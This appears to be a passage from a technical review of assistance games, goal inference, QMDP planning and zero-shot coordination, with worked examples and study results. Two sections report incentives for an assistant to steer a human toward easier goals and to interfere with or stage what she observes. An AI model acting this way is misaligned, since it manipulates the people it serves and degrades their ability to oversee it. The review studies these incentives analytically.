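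CLIPS then chooses its actions by QMDP. In one problem, the human asks the robot to unlock a red door, and there are two. One leads to both of the gems she might want, so CLIPS unlocks that one without having to work out which gem she wants.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 25 household tasks and 30 problems about collecting gems behind locked doors. They compared it with versions that used only the human's words or only her actions. A relative plan length of 1.26 means the plan took 26% more steps than with CLIPS.

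| Evidence used | Belief in true goal, gems | Relative plan length, gems | Belief in true goal, household | Relative plan length, household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| words and actions | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| words only | 0.55 | 1.26 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| actions only | 0.31 | 1.68 | 0.25 | 1.30 |

In the gem problems, CLIPS's choices of how to help also correlated at 0.96 with the average judgement of 100 human participants. All three versions used the same planner, so the differences come from how well they inferred the goal.

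During these tests, CLIPS stopped updating its belief after the instruction so that it had the same information as the human participants. Its uncertainty therefore never disappeared, although QMDP assumes that it will. This did little harm because the words and actions had usually made clear how to help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that planning over beliefs would address QMDP's weaknesses and let the assistant ask questions when it is confused.

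Their paper and the two on shared autonomy also guard against the mistake of treating the assistant's own behaviour as evidence about the goal in the belief update. An assistant that has stood still so far, for example, might conclude that the human wants something she can do alone, and so keep standing still. The update for an assistance POMDP avoids this by using only the probability of the human's action.

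### A different way to estimate action values

Fern and colleagues, whose assistants also average over goals, say that planning ahead is essential when people don't reveal their goals quickly. In their rollouts, the assistant acts once and the user finishes alone, so the assistant never uses what it learns. Rollouts therefore put no value on information. Neither does QMDP, but that is because it assumes the assistant will soon know everything. In the fetching example, if the human could finish alone for an expected reward of 4, waiting would score 3.5 and asking would score 3, so the assistant would still never ask.

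The rollout assistant does act sooner, though, fetching an object once it is 67.5% sure, compared with 97.5% for QMDP. This probably helps explain why, in Fern and colleagues' kitchen study, the assistant with rollouts stepped in earlier than the one that had solved the MDPs in advance.

In helper-action MDPs, Fern and colleagues' simple rule still has a guarantee if the assistant starts with the wrong prior. It then makes at most

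$$H(P_0) + \mathrm{KL}(P_0 \,\|\, P')$$

mistakes on average. The first term is the entropy limit for a correct prior, and the second measures how far the assistant's assumed distribution $P'$ is from the true one, $P_0$. The limit of three mistakes for eight goals holds whatever the true distribution, as long as the assistant treats the goals as equally likely.

### Adding a bonus for information

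The simplest way to make QMDP gather information is to add a weight λ times the expected fall in entropy to each action's score. In the fetching example, asking removes one bit of uncertainty, so its score rises to 9 + λ, and the robot asks if λ is above 0.5.

But no single weight gives the right decision at every belief. The robot should ask below 95% certainty and fetch above it, and at exactly 95% the two actions are worth the same. Any positive bonus therefore makes asking look better than fetching just above 95%, while with no bonus the robot never asks.

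An entropy bonus also rewards learning useless facts. Suppose the robot's belief includes the human's favourite colour, which has no bearing on which object she wants. A question about the colour then gets the same bonus as an equally informative question about the object.

The robot can instead calculate how much an answer would improve its next decision. If it is $p$ sure of the likelier object, fetching now is worth $20p - 10$ and fetching after a truthful answer is worth 10, so the answer is worth $20(1-p)$. This exceeds the penalty of 1 for asking exactly when $p$ is below 0.95, so the rule is optimal here. The rule gives no value to a question about her favourite colour, because the answer would not improve the decision.

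This calculation can miss the value of several weak clues. Suppose the robot is 90% sure of A, and each question reduces its reward by 0.1 but gets the right answer only 80% of the time. One answer in favour of B lowers the belief in A to 69%, so the robot would fetch A anyway and the question seems worthless. A second answer in favour of B lowers it to 36%, so the robot would fetch B instead. A robot that asks once, and asks again only if the first answer favours B, gains about 0.43 on average after subtracting the 0.1 for each question.

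### Looking further ahead

A short exact search can find plans like this. The robot considers each action, updates its belief for each possible observation, and uses QMDP only to score the beliefs at the end of the search. Fern and colleagues expect a small amount of this search to be enough to handle questions.

In the fetching example, one extra step of lookahead lowers the score for waiting from 9.5 to 9, which ties with asking. A second lowers it to 8.5, so the robot asks. If asking a question lowered the score by 3 instead of 1, the robot would need six extra steps before it asked, because each step lowers the score for waiting by only 0.5. The depth a robot needs therefore depends on the task, and the search tree grows exponentially with depth.

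POMCP, DESPOT and SARSOP do full belief-space search. They track what the robot would know throughout the plan, so they can find plans that begin with a question. AssistanceZero tracks this knowledge approximately. Its neural network predicts the goal again after each simulated pair of human and robot actions, and the search uses the new prediction to estimate the reward. This lets a simulated action gain value from what the human's response reveals. Laidlaw and colleagues mainly compare AssistanceZero with PPO, which learns without search, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from gathering information.

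Other evidence for belief-based planning has a similar limitation. According to Javdani and colleagues, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues used SARSOP in 2012 to steer around pedestrians whose destinations were unknown, and did better than when they planned only for the most likely destination. But QMDP also takes every destination into account, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from active learning rather than from averaging over goals.

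Fern and colleagues' deeper searches are a closer comparison, because they add lookahead to an assistant that already averages over goals. The gains were small, but the assistant could not ask questions in either task, and the fetching example suggests that QMDP loses most when asking is possible.

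## What the optimal solution requires of the human

An optimal policy pair achieves its computed value only if the human follows her policy in the pair. The coordinator's solution assumes that both players start from the same prior, that the human knows her decision rule and follows it, that each player sees what the other does, and that θ never changes. Some failures of these assumptions require changing only a formula, while others remove most of the reduction's advantage.

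### Different priors

Both players calculate the robot's belief from $P_0$, so players with different priors can end up using different decision rules.

In the earlier game with four objects and two signals, the best code depends on how likely the human is to want each object. If all four are equally likely, the best code gives each object two digits and is worth 0.81. If the human wants A with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1, it is better to use 0 for A, 10 for B, 110 for C and 111 for D, which is worth about 0.857.

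Suppose the human assumes equal odds, the robot assumes the uneven ones, and each correctly works out the best code for its own prior. When she wants B, she starts with 0, and the robot fetches A. When she wants C, she sends 1 and then 0, and the robot fetches B.

A designer could add the robot's prior to the model as private information. The coordinator would then need a decision rule for the robot too, and the players would have to share a prior over the robot's possible priors.

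### Mistakes

The coordinator's belief update rules out every θ for which the decision rule prescribes a different action from the one the human took. In Malik and colleagues' kitchen example, the rule is to do nothing if she wants a sandwich and make tomatoes if she wants soup. If a human who wants soup hesitates for one step, the robot becomes certain that she wants a sandwich, and nothing she does later can raise the probability of soup above zero. If she makes bread, the update rules out both recipes and the formula divides zero by zero.

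Allowing for mistakes solves both problems. Suppose she follows the rule 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three actions at random. If the robot starts from even odds and sees her do nothing, its belief that she wants the sandwich rises to about 96%, and her later actions can still correct it. She is equally likely to choose bread under either recipe, so that choice leaves the belief unchanged.

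A robot can also be easier to teach if it expects the human to make some mistakes. In their grid navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how close to optimal the robot expected the human to be. The robot did best when it expected behaviour somewhere between random and perfect. It learned nothing from her if it expected random behaviour, and it couldn't distinguish between reward functions with the same best path if it expected perfection.

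### Actions the other player can't see

Suppose the robot can't see the human's action, but both players see the resulting world state. The update becomes

$$b'(\theta) \propto T(s' \mid s, \delta(\theta), a^R)\; b(\theta).$$

The reduction still works. The human's knowledge of her past actions adds nothing to her private information, because θ and the past decision rules already determine those actions. The robot may learn less, though. In the four-object game it would learn nothing, because the signals do not change the state of the world.

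An unreliable sensor is worse, because if the robot sometimes misreads the human's action and she can't tell when, she can no longer calculate its belief. The coordinator then has to give the robot a decision rule with an action for every sequence of readings. With two possible readings per step, there are eight sequences after three steps, so a robot with four actions has 4⁸ = 65,536 possible rules.

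### A goal that changes

If θ changes at random between steps and the human always sees its current value, the belief needs a transition model $P(\theta' \mid \theta)$:

$$b'(\theta') = \frac{\sum_\theta P(\theta' \mid \theta)\;\mathbb{1}[\delta(\theta) = a^H]\; b(\theta)}{\sum_\theta \mathbb{1}[\delta(\theta) = a^H]\; b(\theta)}.$$

If the human switches recipes with probability 0.1 at each step, a robot that is certain of the sandwich will be 90% sure one step later, 82% after two steps and about 76% after three, unless it learns more from her actions.

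The coordinator's hidden state is still a pair $(s, \theta)$. In the modified Bellman update, the transition probability replaces the factor that kept θ constant, and the planner still takes one maximum for each θ. But the belief is no longer the prior restricted to the values not yet ruled out, so the earlier argument that only finitely many beliefs can arise fails. A game without a fixed end is therefore no longer guaranteed to become a finite MDP.

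Another problem arises if the robot can influence θ and each reward depends on what the human wants at that moment. The robot then gains by steering her towards goals that are easier to achieve. If she wants soup, for example, the best policy may be to persuade her to want a sandwich instead, because a sandwich takes fewer moves to make.

### Private observations

The human may also see things that the robot doesn't, such as whether a pan is hot. Her decision rule then needs an action for every combination of θ and what she might have seen so far. With two recipes, four actions and one yes-or-no observation per step, there are 16 possible rules before the first observation, 256 after it, 65,536 after the second and about 4.3 billion after the third.

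As long as the robot has no private observations, the planner can still choose the human's action separately for each of her private histories, as Xie and colleagues do for a better-informed player. This no longer works if both players have private observations. Emmons and colleagues call the general case a partially observable assistance game. Its policies depend on full histories, and finding an optimal pair of policies is NEXP-hard, as it is for two-player Dec-POMDPs in general.

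Private observations also give the assistant a possible reason to hide things. Emmons and colleagues say that an assistant interferes with observations if it picks an action that gives the human less information than another action with the same effects on the world and the reward. They prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to do this in an optimal pair. For example, suppose the assistant installs software that works half the time, and can turn on logging so that the human sees whether it worked. She then either skips an experiment, for a reward of 0, or runs it, for a reward of 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log she skips it, because running it would earn −0.5 on average. With a log she runs it only when the software works, which earns 0.5 on average, so the optimal assistant turns on logging.

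An assistant that knows something the human doesn't may need to interfere with what she sees. In another example, she picks a software version from a list, and only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with the rest of her system. It can't send messages, so its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. If she knows this policy, she learns more from the shortened list than she would from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies without interference, if interference is judged by the assistant's whole policy instead of its single actions. If the assistant can send unlimited free messages, it doesn't need to interfere even in single actions, but they expect real messages to take time and sometimes cause misunderstandings.

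In a third example, the human chooses between two computers, neither built for graphics processors (GPUs). She cares slightly about the brand and strongly about GPUs, and the assistant will later have to choose a machine for her, with or without GPUs. In one optimal solution, she ignores the brand and picks the first computer to signal that she likes GPUs, or the second to signal that she doesn't. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible because she and the assistant would have had to agree on the code beforehand. If she just picks her favourite brand, the assistant's best response is to make one computer look like a GPU machine and see which she chooses.

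### Three codes for one kitchen

Even in the standard game, the optimal solution can require the human to follow a code that the robot knows. In Malik and colleagues' two-recipe kitchen, where the robot starts with meat, the human can signal that she wants a sandwich by waiting, but only because the robot knows she would have made tomatoes if she had wanted soup.

Two other codes always succeed as well:

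| Code | If she wants a sandwich | If she wants soup |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | do nothing | tomatoes |
| Bread for sandwich | bread | tomatoes |
| Bread for soup | do nothing | bread |

Bread has opposite meanings in the last two codes. Consider one robot that answers bread with more bread, to finish a sandwich, and another that answers it with tomatoes, to continue the soup. Both make bread after anything else. If the recipes are equally likely, the chances of success are:

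| Human's code | Robot reads bread as "sandwich" | Robot reads bread as "soup" |
|---|---|---|
| Bread for sandwich | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bread for soup | 0.5 | 1 |

Each of these policies belongs to an optimal pair, but a mismatched pair fails for one of the two recipes. The waiting code never uses bread, so it succeeds with either robot. Although it looks the strangest of the three, this makes it the safest for a human who doesn't know which robot she has.

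Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that nobody can program a real human to follow the computed policy, but suggested that it might still help to train people to be better teachers. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' learning algorithms let the players develop a shared code over many rounds, but two players preparing a single meal don't have time to develop one.

### Coordinating without an agreement

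Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, look for policies that work with a partner who has trained separately. In their simplest example, two players each choose one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 0.9 for one particular lever and 1 for any of the other nine. A planner that only maximises the joint reward would choose one of the nine. But nothing distinguishes those levers from each other, so players who trained separately would match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average, whereas they would earn 0.9 every time if both chose the odd lever.

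Other-play finds such policies by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\; J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)),$$

where $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In Hanabi, for example, the relabellings swap card colours. A standard Hanabi program averaged 23.97 points with the partner it had trained with, but 2.52 with separately trained partners. Adding other-play raised the second figure to 15.32 and left the first almost unchanged. For a stronger version of the program, scores with separately trained partners rose from 17.65 to 22.07.

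Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play one game with an other-play program and one with a program trained only with itself. The players knew nothing about either program. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second, so avoiding arbitrary codes seems to help with people as well.

Other-play can't choose between the two codes in the earlier game with two buttons and two objects. Swapping the buttons' names changes nothing in the game but turns one code into the other, so each code has an expected reward of only 0.5 under other-play. If the human earns an extra 0.1 for pressing the button of the colour she wants, the buttons are no longer interchangeable, and other-play selects the code in which the colours match.

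*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) extends other-play to players with different sets of actions, which most assistance games need. It also shows that other-play can itself have several incompatible solutions. Players can fix this with a shared tie-breaking rule, but they would have to agree on the rule, and other-play was meant to make such agreements unnecessary.

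Most people would match the colours even without the bonus, because a red button suggests a red object. Game theorists call an option that stands out in this way a focal point. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use what a human would do alone to make one code stand out. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) formalises focal points by sorting equilibria into groups of interchangeable members. If exactly one equilibrium is alone in its group, as the 0.9 lever is, it is the focal point.

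Partners can also disagree about which option stands out. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), the language model DeepSeek V3.2 played a game in which matching on any number from 2 to 10 earned the maximum. It chose 6, the midpoint, but a partner who thought the lowest number stood out would have chosen 2. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to look at the same conspicuous objects as their partners, and reports better coordination with unfamiliar partners.

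People can also learn codes that nobody would guess. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) measures how much less often Hanabi players misplay a card than the literal content of the hints predicts. The difference was 26 percentage points for people, 22 for the trained agents that relied most on conventions, and under 2 for an agent trained to take hints literally. People stood out most in their use of hints that point to a card other than the one they touch. The human players came from a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so the result shows what people can do with instruction rather than what they would do with an unfamiliar robot.

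### Simulated humans

Malik and colleagues compared the optimal pair with a pair in which the human acts as if she were alone and the robot expects her to. With three ingredients, the optimal pair always made the right dish, while the other pair failed up to half the time. In the two-recipe case, a human working alone starts with bread half the time if she wants a sandwich and a third of the time if she wants soup, so a robot that sees her start with bread assigns only a 60% probability to the sandwich.

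This comparison changes both players at once, so it can't show which of them makes the difference. Another experiment, with three ingredients and four recipes, crossed the robot's model of the human with her actual behaviour. The table shows how often the pair made the right dish:

| Actual human | Robot expects rational teacher | Robot expects Boltzmann teacher | Robot expects rational loner | Robot expects Boltzmann loner | Average |
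|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational teacher | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Boltzmann teacher | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Rational loner | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Boltzmann loner | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

The human's behaviour mattered far more than the robot's model of it. The averages ranged from 0.41 to 0.94 across humans but only from 0.66 to 0.77 across robots. A robot that expected a rational loner did perfectly with a rational teacher, so most of the benefit came from the teaching itself.

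Small differences in this table mean little. A robot that correctly models the human as a rational loner should do at least as well with her as any other robot, but it scored 0.70, while the robot that modeled her as a rational teacher scored 0.74. That difference must come from chance or approximate planning.

In a larger version, Malik and colleagues tried ten combinations of errors and biases, each with and without teaching. Some of these humans had a habit of waiting, which could interfere with a code that gives waiting a meaning. Teaching again led to much higher success rates. All these humans were programs, so the experiments can't show which row of the table describes real people.

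### Wrongly expecting to be taught

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which mistake is worse, expecting a teacher who isn't teaching or failing to expect one who is. Let $H_0$ be a human who acts as if alone and $R_0$ the best response to her. Let $H_1$ be a teacher who does at least as well with $R_0$ as $H_0$ does, and $R_1$ the best response to $H_1$. If $U$ is the team's expected reward, then

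$$U(H_0, R_1) \le U(H_0, R_0) \le U(H_1, R_0) \le U(H_1, R_1).$$

The outer two inequalities hold because each robot is a best response, and the middle one holds by the definition of $H_1$. A robot that fails to expect teaching therefore never does worse than one that wrongly expects it.

They also tested both robots on recorded paths from 60 people crossing a grid with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or carried a penalty, and the robots had to infer which. One group earned points only for their own path. A second group also earned points for how well another person did after seeing it. As the proof predicts, the robot that expected teaching did worse with the first group than the other robot did with the second. Even with the second group, who were trying to teach, the robot that expected teaching was slightly less accurate than the other robot, but the difference was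 not significant.

Part of the explanation may be that people teach in different ways, or not at all. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of those who were trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%, too small a drop to explain the whole result. Their participants gave one-way demonstrations, so the study doesn't show what happens when the human and the robot act together and respond to each other.

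### A pilot study with twelve people

Malik and colleagues tested joint play with people in what they call a very preliminary study. Twelve participants cooked with two virtual robots, one computed from the joint solution and one computed on the assumption that the human acts as an expert working alone. Each participant played once with each robot at each of four difficulty levels, from two to five recipes.

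Overall, the joint-solution robot succeeded only marginally more often, and the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08). Its advantage depended significantly on the number of recipes (p = 0.002). The robots performed similarly with two, three or four recipes, and the joint-solution robot did much better with five, though the five-recipe comparison rests on 12 attempts per robot. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the joint-solution robot, and nine found it easier to work with.

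The participants were ten men and two women aged 18 to 25, and ten of the twelve had a technical background. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be unusually good at working with these robots. The researchers told participants which robot was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer" that didn't, which could have influenced their behaviour and ratings. The pilot suggests that people can play something close to their half of the solution in a two-step task when they know what the robot expects. It can't show whether they would do so without being told, or in a longer task.
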